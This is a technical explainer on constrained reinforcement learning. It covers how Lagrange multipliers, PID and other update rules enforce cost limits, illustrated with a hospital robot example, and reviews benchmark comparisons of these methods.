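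The gap can also reappear when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must meet their limit for every transition probability in a given range. It constructs an example where the gap is non-zero but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The averaging argument fails because the worst case can differ from one policy to another.

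### Adding the multiplier to the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed penalty weight can enforce the limits in one ordinary task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions it monitors, and otherwise as much time as possible at its base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

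With fixed weights, the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half the time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent should stay in that weight's region forever. The correct policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, but then every policy ties, so finding the correct one is as hard as the original problem.

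To fix this, they treat the multipliers as part of the state, so that the policy receives the agent's position and the current values of λ. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of positions and multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, because every sampled λ defines a single reward. The multipliers start to adjust only once the agent is running. After each block of steps, a multiplier rises if the agent has fallen short of the corresponding requirement and falls if the agent has exceeded it.

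In the corridor, such a robot learns to drive fast when λ is below 1 and slow when it is above 1. Suppose λ starts at zero, increases by 0.15 after each fast trip and decreases by 0.15 after each slow one, so that it tracks how far the robot has gone over its budget so far. The robot makes seven fast trips, which bring λ to 1.05, and then alternates between slow and fast. It drives fast on 53 of the first 100 trips and 503 of the first 1,000, so its average cost approaches the limit without any coin tosses.

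Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed amount, which is smaller when the multiplier updates are smaller. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each block of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run averages. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

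This guarantee applies to the sequence of actions, not to any single policy along the way. If an engineer froze λ at 0.9, the corridor robot would drive fast forever. The multiplier must therefore keep updating after deployment, so the agent must be able to measure its costs there. The guarantee also allows early violations, such as the seven fast trips at the start. Averaging all the policies from the run would remove the need to keep updating the multiplier, but with neural networks this generally means storing every policy.

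### Penalising only the excess

A fixed weight on the overshoot, instead of on the total cost, behaves quite differently. In the corridor the score becomes

p − w·max(0, p − 1/2)

The score rises with p up to p = 1/2, because there is no penalty in that range. Beyond that point, the score falls if w is above 1. Any weight above 1 therefore makes the fair coin the only best policy, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations, from their criticism of fixed penalties.

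But this overshoot is a property of the average, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm receives its reward one step at a time. A single fast trip is not enough to determine whether the robot drives fast too often. If the designer penalizes each trip for its own excess, every fast trip exceeds the limit of 1/2 by 1/2, and the average score becomes (1 − w/2)p. The best policy then jumps from always fast to always slow at w = 2, so the original problem returns.

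In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) instead apply the budget to each episode. They include the cost so far in the state, so the agent can act on how much of its budget remains. There is no penalty while an episode stays within budget, but once it exceeds the budget, the agent loses λ times the episode's entire cost, including the part below the limit.

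The table shows the result for a shift of two corridor trips with a total budget of 1.

| Fast trips | Reward | Cost | Score with an ordinary penalty | Score with a penalty only above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2λ | 2 − 2λ |

With the ordinary penalty, the best choice switches from two fast trips to none at λ = 1. If the penalty applies to over-budget episodes instead, one fast trip is the best choice for any λ above 1/2.

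Jiang and colleagues state that raising their penalty guarantees a compliant policy, unlike standard methods that adjust λ during training. It is more useful to compare their method with a large ordinary penalty weight. In the corridor, such a weight also produces compliance, but only by driving the cost to zero, while their method lets the robot use its cost budget.

The theorems in their earlier paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), show how large λ has to be. With an infinite λ, the best policy keeps every episode within budget. For compliance on average, it is enough that

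λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/φ*

where Ψ* is the best return without any limit and Ψ̄ is the best return when every episode must stay within budget. To find φ*, take the largest average cost that within-budget episodes can contribute and subtract it from the budget. For the two-trip shift, Ψ* is 2 and Ψ̄ is 1, but φ* is zero because a robot can spend exactly its whole budget every time. The formula then gives no finite threshold, although any λ above 1/2 is enough. It is a sufficient condition and can be very cautious.

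A large λ also enforces a stricter requirement than a limit on the average. Suppose a faster route earns one extra point per shift and has a 1% chance of causing three collisions, with no collisions otherwise. Its average cost is 0.03, far below a budget of 1, but its expected penalty is 0.03λ, which outweighs the extra point when λ is above about 33. The designer may want this stricter requirement. Jiang and colleagues suggest it for electric cars, which must never run out of charge before reaching a charging station. If only the average needs to stay within the limit, the method can give up return unnecessarily. To reduce this effect, one of their algorithms lowers λ by 5% when no recent episode has exceeded the budget, so in practice the weight isn't completely fixed.

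### Can one reward express a limit?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as preferences between probability distributions over possible histories, and shows that the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals whose preferences obey five axioms. Four come from standard expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when an event is added to the start of a history. A limit on average cost can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

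Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, cannot reverse a preference between them. In the corridor, the compliance rule ranks always slow above always fast, because always fast breaks the limit. Mixing always fast evenly with always slow gives the fair coin, which complies and earns half a point. Mixing always slow with itself gives always slow, which earns nothing. The rule therefore ranks the fair coin above always slow, which reverses the original preference.

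Continuity means that if three options are ranked best, middle and worst, some mix of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the fair coin is best, always slow is in the middle and always fast is worst. Adding even a tiny share of always fast to the fair coin pushes the average cost above 1/2, which makes the mix worse than always slow. The fair coin alone is strictly better than always slow, so no mix is exactly as good.

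No single reward can make the fair coin the only best policy. Whatever rewards the designer assigns to fast and slow trips, the fair coin's expected reward is halfway between them, so it can never be higher than both. A limit on the average applies to the whole distribution of trips, and a reward for an individual trip cannot express it.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* examines goals that violate continuity and represents them using rewards with several components in strict order of priority. An agent might first minimise its violations, then maximise its return among the policies that tie. This suits a hard limit of zero but does not capture the corridor's limit of 1/2, because a strict priority order still obeys independence. An agent that always puts lower cost first would drive slowly on every trip.

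### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that designers should use explicit constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They argue that penalty weights, besides failing on dented frontiers, take a lot of computation to tune. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to use only half of its connections. Finding a suitable penalty weight by repeatedly halving the search range took seven complete training runs. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

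In a second experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 reached the target. The Lagrangian method achieved 84% accuracy at the limit, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Both experiments involve classification rather than reinforcement learning, where an agent's behaviour also changes the data it learns from, so the advantage may not fully carry over.

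They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability. An inspector can check whether the robot stays within two collisions per shift, and raising that limit to three is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 6 to 4 can have the same effect on the robot while looking like routine tuning. The hospital could still count collisions under a fixed penalty, but it would have no stated figure to compare the count with.

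Ramirez and colleagues also discuss the objections that constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties don't solve the second problem either. They accept that a penalty is often better for a preference, such as reducing a quantity for which no threshold makes sense.

If avoiding a loud night-time trip through the corridor is worth 3 points to the hospital, a penalty weight of 3 expresses that directly. A limit of two loud trips would forbid a third even if it were worth 10 points, and would not discourage the first two. The sudden switch from fast to slow is also appropriate when the weight reflects what the hospital values. If a unit of cost in the one-state corridor is worth 0.9 points to the hospital, the robot should drive fast every time.

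## How does the Lagrange multiplier move during training?

If the hospital has a limit in mind instead of a price per collision, the training procedure has to find λ itself. It does this by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to estimate J_C.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small positive step size.
3. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that raises J_R − λJ_C.

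Suppose λ is 3, η is 0.5, and a batch of shifts averages four collisions when the limit is two. Then λ rises by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, to 4, and the next policy change puts more weight on avoiding collisions. If the following batch averages 1.2 collisions, λ falls by 0.4, to 3.6. The maximum in step 2, the *gradient-ascent update*, stops λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for collisions.

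Implementations differ in how they estimate the cost. Tessler and colleagues measure the designer's original constraint over whole episodes for step 2, but use a discounted penalty for step 3 because a critic can learn it more easily. The policy therefore trains on an approximation of the constraint, while λ still responds to the constraint itself. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost, because λ may change too quickly for a single critic of the combined score to track.

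### Why theory wants a slow multiplier

Convergence proofs for this kind of algorithm, which go back to Borkar's 2005 paper, usually assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. The penalty is then nearly constant while the policy learns, so step 3 is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. By the time λ changes noticeably, the policy has adapted to the current penalty, so the measured violation shows whether that penalty is high enough. If both change at similar speeds, λ may keep rising because the policy hasn't yet responded to the last increase.

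Tessler and colleagues state the condition in terms of two step sizes, η₁(k) for λ and η₂(k) for the policy at update k. Each must sum to infinity over all updates, so that neither λ nor the policy stalls. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random errors average out. The ratio η₁(k)/η₂(k) must also shrink to zero. Step sizes of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy meet all three requirements.

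Under these conditions, they prove that training converges to a compliant policy with probability one. The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, so a policy can't get stuck violating the limit at a point where small changes no longer reduce the cost. It guarantees only a local optimum, which may not have the highest return of any compliant policy.

Stooke and colleagues point out that if the multiplier adjusts slowly, training can produce many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees of eventual convergence don't limit how long it takes. A run can oscillate for any finite time and still meet such a guarantee.

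### Circling the limit

The one-state corridor shows how the oscillation arises. There, p is both the chance of driving fast and the average cost, and the solution is p = 1/2 with λ = 1. The Lagrangian, p − λ(p − 1/2), rises with p at a rate of 1 − λ, so a simple model of training is

p′ = 1 − λ

λ′ = p − 1/2

where the prime means the rate of change over training time. Let x = p − 1/2, the amount by which the cost is above the limit. Then x′ = 1 − λ, and differentiating again gives x″ = −λ′ = −x, or

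x″ + x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If training starts at p = 0.8 and λ = 1, the solution is p = 1/2 + 0.3 cos t and λ = 1 + 0.3 sin t.

| Point in the cycle | p | λ | Next movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 1.0 | λ rises and p starts to fall |
| One quarter | 0.5 | 1.3 | p falls below the limit |
| Half | 0.2 | 1.0 | λ falls and p starts to rise |
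| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.7 | p rises above the limit |

λ peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down when it should stop. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag while training a simulated four-legged robot. Over a full cycle, the corridor robot's average cost is exactly 1/2, but its current policy violates the limit half the time.

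Real training happens in discrete steps, which can make the oscillation worse. If p and λ update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update, so a deviation of 0.3 becomes 0.49 after 100 updates. If the policy instead uses the newly updated λ, as in the loop above, p and λ keep circling the solution without drifting outwards.

Slowing λ down doesn't solve the problem in the corridor. If λ starts at zero and moves much more slowly than p, it ends up close to 1, but p still swings all the way between 0 and 1. The best policy flips at λ = 1, so even a tiny movement of λ around that value eventually reverses the robot's behaviour.

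Averaging several training runs can hide these swings. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable in the average, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

The choice of *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy from one point in training, therefore matters. In the corridor, the checkpoint with the highest return, at p = 0.8, also violates the limit most. The average cost over the training run would not show this, so the hospital needs to measure the cost of the checkpoint it plans to deploy.

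### Damping the oscillation

The gradient-ascent update overshoots because λ depends on accumulated past violations. Suppose λ also includes a term proportional to the current violation, so that λ = I + Kx, where I accumulates the violations and I′ = x. The policy equation becomes x′ = 1 − I − Kx, and differentiating it gives

x″ + Kx′ + x = 0

The middle term acts like friction. Over each full cycle, the deviation shrinks to about 53% of its previous size with K = 0.2 and to less than 3% with K = 1. At K = 2 the oscillation disappears, and raising K further slows the return to the limit. With K = 10, a deviation takes about ten units of training time to fall by two thirds.

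Stooke and colleagues derive the general version of this equation, in which friction depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The corridor's return and cost are both linear in p, so it has no curvature and therefore no friction of its own. In other problems, the curvature can provide enough friction for gradient ascent to settle. A proportional term adds friction in the direction that changes the cost and never removes any.

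Their PID rule adds a derivative term as well. The name stands for proportional, integral and derivative, a standard combination in industrial controllers. After each batch, the rule computes:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the *gains*. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to gradient ascent with step size K_I.

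| Term | Problem it addresses | Effect of a noisy cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Integral (I) | A violation that persists | Averages errors over many batches, unless K_I is large |
| Proportional (Δ) | Slow response and oscillation | Passes each error straight to λ, multiplied by K_P |
| Derivative (D) | A rising cost that is about to overshoot | Combines the errors of two batches and raises λ on average |

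Suppose the hospital uses K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 1. The accumulated sum is 4, and the batch average has just risen from 3 to 3.5 collisions. The violation is 1.5, which brings the sum to 5.5, so λ = 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.8. If the next batch averages exactly two collisions, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and λ drops to 0.55. With gradient ascent alone, λ would have been 0.55 after each batch.

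The integral term is still necessary, because it can hold λ above zero when the violation is zero. In the corridor, with only a proportional term, λ can reach 1 only if the cost stays 1/K_P above the limit. At K_P = 4, the robot would settle into driving fast on 75% of its trips.

The derivative term is zero when costs fall, so that it doesn't slow an improvement. But this means that noisy estimates can make it raise λ even when the policy hasn't changed. If the errors in successive batches are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one collision, D averages about 0.56 for a policy whose true cost is constant. The integral term can offset this over time. Stooke and colleagues smooth the signals for the proportional and derivative terms to limit the effect of noise.

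The extra terms don't always help: *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a standard Lagrangian baseline, even after considerable tuning.

### Getting the last policy to converge

A method has *last-iterate convergence* if the current policy and multiplier approach a solution, not just their averages over training. Moskovitz and colleagues obtain it with optimistic updates, which replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the corridor, the policy update uses 2λ_k − λ_{k−1} instead of λ_k. This is the value λ would take next if its latest change repeated. The update to λ uses a similar prediction of the violation, so the policy and λ each start to change direction before the other has gone too far.

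They also prove that making only one of the two updates optimistic isn't enough in general, and the corridor helps to explain why. The optimistic updates of λ add up to the usual accumulated violation plus a proportional term with gain K = η. This term damps the motion just enough to cancel the outward drift caused by finite steps, so the pair keeps circling. The result doesn't rule out PID, because its designer can choose a larger proportional gain. In the corridor, a gain somewhat above η is enough for the pair to settle.

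Ding and colleagues study two methods that use the same constant step size for the policy and λ. One adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, and a term that pulls λ towards zero, both with a small weight τ. These additions damp the oscillation but move where training settles. In the corridor, λ now rises at a rate of p − 1/2 − τλ, so it stops changing when the cost is τλ above the limit. With τ = 0.05, the robot settles at driving fast on about 55% of its trips. A smaller τ reduces this violation, and a slightly stricter limit during training can remove it. Ding and colleagues prove that the policies approach an optimal compliant policy, although progress slows as they get closer.

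The other method uses optimistic updates for both the policy and λ. Each update eventually shrinks the error by a constant factor that depends on the problem. Both guarantees assume that some policy stays within the limit by a positive margin.

These results are weaker for neural networks. Ding and colleagues extend the entropy method to approximate policies, but the result holds only up to an error that depends on the quality of the approximation. Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence when the problem is written in terms of the share of time spent on each state and action, but rely on experiments for neural networks.

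### A controller that estimates disturbances

A PID rule with fixed gains may suit one stage of training and not another, because the effect of λ on the cost changes as the policy learns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method that estimates unexplained changes and counteracts them. They model the cost as

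cost″ = f − λ

where f stands for everything else that affects the cost, such as noise and the policy's pursuit of reward. (The printed model adds λ, but the published update follows only if λ is subtracted.) An *observer* keeps a running estimate of f by comparing the cost's actual movement with the movement expected from λ. Its gain, ω, determines how quickly the estimate adapts. λ then includes the estimate of f, which cancels the disturbance, and terms that steer the cost towards a target r.

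Let e be the cost minus the target. After substitution, the rule becomes

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + (k_d + ω)e′ + ωk_p∫e − r″

where k_p and k_d are constants chosen by the designer. The observer has disappeared into the gains. If r stays at the limit and ω is constant, this is an ordinary PID rule, so the difference from PID comes from changing r and ω during training.

The target starts at the policy's initial cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the hospital robot starts at ten collisions per shift with no upward or downward trend, the target falls to 7.9 after one unit of the schedule's time, 3.6 after three and 2.3 after five. The schedule avoids a sudden rise in λ at the start, but it allows early violations by design. A robot that averages five collisions while its target is 7.9 is ahead of schedule, even though it is over the limit.

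Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum value for ω from how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost and its rate of change. They estimate both sensitivities during training from differences between successive costs, then keep ω above the minimum. Each estimate is the largest ratio observed, so two nearly equal costs with noisy trends could produce a very large gain. For the simplified model, they prove that the observer estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control does. The designer still has to choose k_p, k_d and how fast the target tightens.

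### An all-or-nothing response

The opponent in the Lagrangian game chooses λ after seeing the policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the opponent's exact response to a fixed policy is all or nothing. The opponent minimises λ(d − c), where d is the limit and c is the policy's average cost, so λ is zero when c is below d and jumps to its cap when c is above d. At c = d, any permitted λ is equally good. With a limit of two collisions, a rise in the policy's average from 1.99 to 2.01 would therefore move λ from zero to its cap, even with perfect cost measurements. Gradient ascent avoids this jump by moving λ only a small step towards zero or the cap at each update.

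Adding λ²/(2β) to the opponent's objective also removes the jump. The best response becomes λ = β(c − d) above the limit, up to the cap, which is the proportional term of a PID rule. It remains zero until the policy violates the limit. Structural Dual Adaptation starts earlier by minimising

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

Here R and C are the return and cost of a single episode, E is the average over episodes, and τ and β are positive constants. Between zero and the cap, the solution satisfies

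λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where m(λ) is a weighted average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a higher penalised return, R − λC. If every episode costs the same, m equals c, and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit. It starts even earlier if the episodes with the highest returns also have high costs. With τ = 1, the default, an episode that scores 10 points less than another gets less than 1/20,000 of its weight, so a single episode can dominate m.

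After each batch, a numerical search finds the λ that minimises the expression, so the designer doesn't need to choose a step size for λ. λ changes smoothly but can still change quickly. On a simulated four-legged robot, it changed more than ten times as much per update as it did under gradient ascent.

Because the rule computes λ from the current batch, it has no integral term to remove a lasting violation. In the corridor, λ must equal 1 for the policy to settle on a mix of fast and slow trips. At that value m equals p, so the formula gives p = 1/4 + 1/(2β). The robot drives fast on 75% of trips at β = 1, meets the limit exactly at β = 2, and drives fast on 37.5% of trips at β = 4. Yu and colleagues also prove exact optimality only for a particular value of β, which depends on the optimal multiplier and so is unknown in advance. For other values they bound the violation. A larger β tightens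 the bound when the cap is high enough, but their convergence proof holds only for small β. The proofs cover small problems with a table of states and actions. In their experiments, which use neural networks, the final average cost stayed below the limit for all six values of β they tried.

### Settings that favour return or compliance

The starting value of λ determines whether training approaches the limit from above or below. Suppose η is 0.05 in the corridor. If λ starts at zero and the robot drives fast on every trip until λ reaches 1, λ rises by 0.025 per update and the violation lasts for 40 updates. If λ starts at 3, the robot drives slowly for 80 updates and earns nothing. A run that stops early keeps some of the bias from its starting value. Stooke and colleagues note that even starting at the optimal λ doesn't ensure compliance, because the policy only partly adapts at each update.

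A small step size for λ puts more weight on return early in training, because the penalty builds up more slowly. In the corridor model, multiplying the violation by η in the equation for λ gives x″ + ηx = 0. Quadrupling η halves both the length of each cycle and the cost swing caused by a wrong starting value of λ. Stooke and colleagues also found, on a four-legged robot, that oscillations became shorter and smaller as they raised the step size, and eventually disappeared. Returns fell at the highest settings, where noise drove λ rapidly between extremes and many updates taught the robot mainly about reward or mainly about cost, instead of balancing the two.

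Some implementations cap λ to keep training stable. If the cap is too low, λ gets stuck there and becomes a fixed penalty weight. The hospital needs a λ between 5 and 20 to make Steady the best of the five policies, so a cap of 4 would favour Brisk however long training lasts. Ding and colleagues use a bound that helps with this choice. If some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, then

optimal λ ≤ (best compliant return − that policy's return) / ξ

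Creeper earns 40 points and stays 1.5 collisions below the limit, while Steady earns 70, so the bound is (70 − 40)/1.5 = 20 points per collision. The designer won't know the best compliant return before training, but can use any upper estimate instead. The cap should be somewhat above the bound. In the corridor, for example, a cap of exactly 1 would never give the robot a reason to slow down.

With a high cap, λ may rise far above the value needed to enforce the limit during a long violation, and the policy may give up a lot of return while λ comes back down. Large values of λ also make the policy's updates larger, which can destabilise learning. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, the return has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. The division limits the size of the update without changing which policy is best for a given λ.

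Multiplying every reward by ten raises both the optimal λ and the break-even weight tenfold. If the gains stay the same, λ climbs too slowly, and the robot spends longer above the limit. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the return gradient largely removes this effect. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in one task, the learning curves were nearly identical with gradient rescaling and very different without it. Gradient rescaling could still amplify noise when collisions become so rare that the cost gradient is close to zero.

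### When normalisation changes the weights

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to fine-tune language models, has a normalisation step that interacts with λ. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely.

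Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with Lagrange multipliers that share a total weight of 1 with the reward. They compare two orders of calculation. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before normalising, the effective weight on the normalised cost is

λ_C × σ_C / σ_S

where λ_C is the multiplier on the cost, σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost in the group, and σ_S is that of the combined score. The reward's weight changes in the same way. If the algorithm normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them, the weights are simply the multipliers.

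Suppose a group of simulated hospital shifts has a standard deviation of 20 points in return and one collision in cost, with no correlation between them. Both multipliers are 0.5. Combining return and cost first gives effective weights of about 1.00 on return and 0.05 on cost, so cost has little influence. But if every shift earns the same return, all the variation in the combined score comes from collisions, and the effective weight on cost is exactly 1 for any nonzero multiplier.

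Girgis and colleagues observed errors in both directions. In a grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. When the terms were combined before normalisation, both violation rates fell close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. When the terms were normalised separately, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%.

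In a driving task, combining first had the opposite effect. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area was close to its maximum, but the car still fell short of the 99% target and kept gaining progress along its route. In the final test on real scenes, it stayed on the drivable area in 88.7% of cases, compared with 92.8% when the algorithm normalised separately, both below the target.

They also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems with short reasoning, treating correctness as a constraint. With the largest model, combining before normalising produced answers less than half as long as normalising separately did, but only 73.1% were correct, compared with 88.7%.

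Separate normalisation makes the multipliers more predictable, but λ no longer sets a fixed number of points per collision. In the hospital example, one collision offsets 20 points when the multipliers are equal, because the standard deviation of the returns is 20 times that of the collisions. If the returns in another group have a standard deviation of 5, the same multipliers make a collision offset 5 points. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

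## Which multiplier update works best in experiments?

No rule for updating λ works best on every task and at every limit. In a broad comparison by researchers who invented none of the rules they tested, gradient ascent produced the best compliant policies in 7 of 16 tests, PID in 6 and a fixed weight in 2. Newer rules usually beat gradient ascent and PID in their inventors' own tests, but the inventors did not tune the older rules as carefully.

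The early evidence favoured PID. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments with it, studied the effect of each gain, and found that it made training steadier than gradient ascent. Spoor and colleagues ran a broader comparison (latest version March 2026) on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated test environments.

### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

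In four of the tasks, a small robot on a flat area has to drive in circles (Circle), reach a goal (Goal), press buttons (Button) or push a box (Push) while avoiding certain objects or zones. In the other four, a jointed body (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) has to move forward as fast as possible while keeping to a speed limit.

Spoor and colleagues first mapped the return–cost frontier of each task by training PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per value. Each run lasted 35 million time steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training.

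They then compared three ways of setting λ: a fixed weight, gradient ascent and PID. The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the small robot, and 25 and 400 for the running bodies. The fixed weight was the value at which the smoothed cost curve from the first experiment crossed the limit. The total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

Finding the fixed weight took 250 runs per task, which the other two rules did not need. The weight also did not carry over between tasks. At a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 for Push to 4.33 for Button, even though gradient rescaling gave λ the same meaning in each task.

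### Three frontier shapes

The frontier for Circle is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 50 would reduce return only a little, while tightening it from 20 towards zero would reduce it a lot. The frontier for Button is almost straight, so lowering the limit by one unit reduces return by about the same amount at any point. The frontier for Hopper is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and then steep again.

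If the designer can randomise between policies, Hopper's true frontier can't have a dent like this, so either PPO missed better policies in the middle stretch or noise distorted the curve. In a related oddity, Hopper's return rises slightly over a short range as λ increases. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing over highly variable runs may explain this rise.

Smoothing may also make Circle's frontier look more gradual than it is. The fixed weight that should have given a cost of 25 gave 4.75 instead. If the cost drops abruptly near that weight, as it does in the one-state corridor, smoothing would turn the drop into a slope that crosses 25 at a weight that doesn't produce that cost.

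Spoor and colleagues find steeper slopes in the running tasks and conclude that limits are more restrictive there, although they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost. Slopes in different units aren't comparable, so percentages are a better guide. With gradient ascent, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return by 71% in Goal and by 92% in Button. In Circle, the return was 41.8 at a limit of 25 and 42.4 at a limit of 10.

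### No rule wins everywhere

The table shows which method had the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Task | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed weight | PID |
| Goal | Gradient ascent | None complied |
| Button | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Push | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Hopper | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Walker2d | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent |
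| HalfCheetah | PID | Fixed weight |
| Ant | PID | Gradient ascent |

Gradient ascent met the limit in 12 of the 16 tests, compared with nine each for PID and the fixed weight. When gradient ascent missed, its average cost was at most 11% over the limit. PID's worst result was in Goal at a limit of 10.

That failure was probably due more to the chosen gains than to PID control. Spoor and colleagues set both the proportional and the integral gain to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero. Their step size for gradient ascent, which plays the same role as the integral gain, was 350 times as large, at 0.035. In Goal, the PID policies ended about 17 above the limit. If λ changes once every 20,000 time steps, a violation of that size takes about 570 updates to raise the integral term by 1. At that rate, the 1,750 updates in the whole run would raise it by only about 3, while the fixed weight chosen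 for this limit was 4.67.

Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting, which they describe as the most common in practice. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same software library to test ADRC, set the proportional gain to 0.1 and the integral and derivative gains to 0.01. Their proportional gain was 1,000 times the one Spoor and colleagues used, and their integral gain was 100 times as large, so a result for "PID" in one study may not apply to the other.

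Many of the differences between methods were also small compared with the variation between runs. In Hopper at a limit of 400, PID beat gradient ascent by 31 points, but the standard deviations were 160 and 141. A count of seven wins to six is therefore weak evidence that one rule is better.

Because of the same variation, many policies can violate the limit even when the average cost is within it. In Hopper with a limit of 25, gradient ascent averaged a cost of 24.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2 between runs. If those costs are normally distributed, about 47% of runs produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

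### Violating policies that win because training failed

In 15 of the 16 tests, at least one method kept within the limit, but in nine of those a method that broke the limit had the highest return. Some of these gaps in return exist because keeping within the limit lowers the return a policy can reach, and others because the compliant method trained badly. The difference between these two causes matters a lot in the Ant results at a limit of 25.

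| Rule | Return | Cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | −2,602 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Gradient ascent | 3,387 | 27.8 | No |
| PID | 3,332 | 18.6 | Yes |

If the designer had tried only the fixed weight and gradient ascent, compliance would seem to lower the return by almost 6,000 points. The break-even weight would be 5,990/27.2, about 220 points per unit of cost. PID met the same limit with a return less than 2% below that of gradient ascent. Against PID, the break-even weight is only 55/9.2, about 6 points per unit of cost.

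The limit therefore can't explain the fixed weight's negative return. The fixed-weight runs had a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that some of them failed badly. Even whether gradient ascent violated the limit is uncertain, because its average cost was only 2.8 above the limit and the standard deviation across ten runs was 5.0.

The results for Ant at a limit of 400 point to another training failure. Relaxing a limit can't lower the best possible return, because every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. Yet when the limit rose from 25 to 400, the return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 with gradient ascent and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID. The policies trained for a limit of 25 would have outscored every compliant method at 400.

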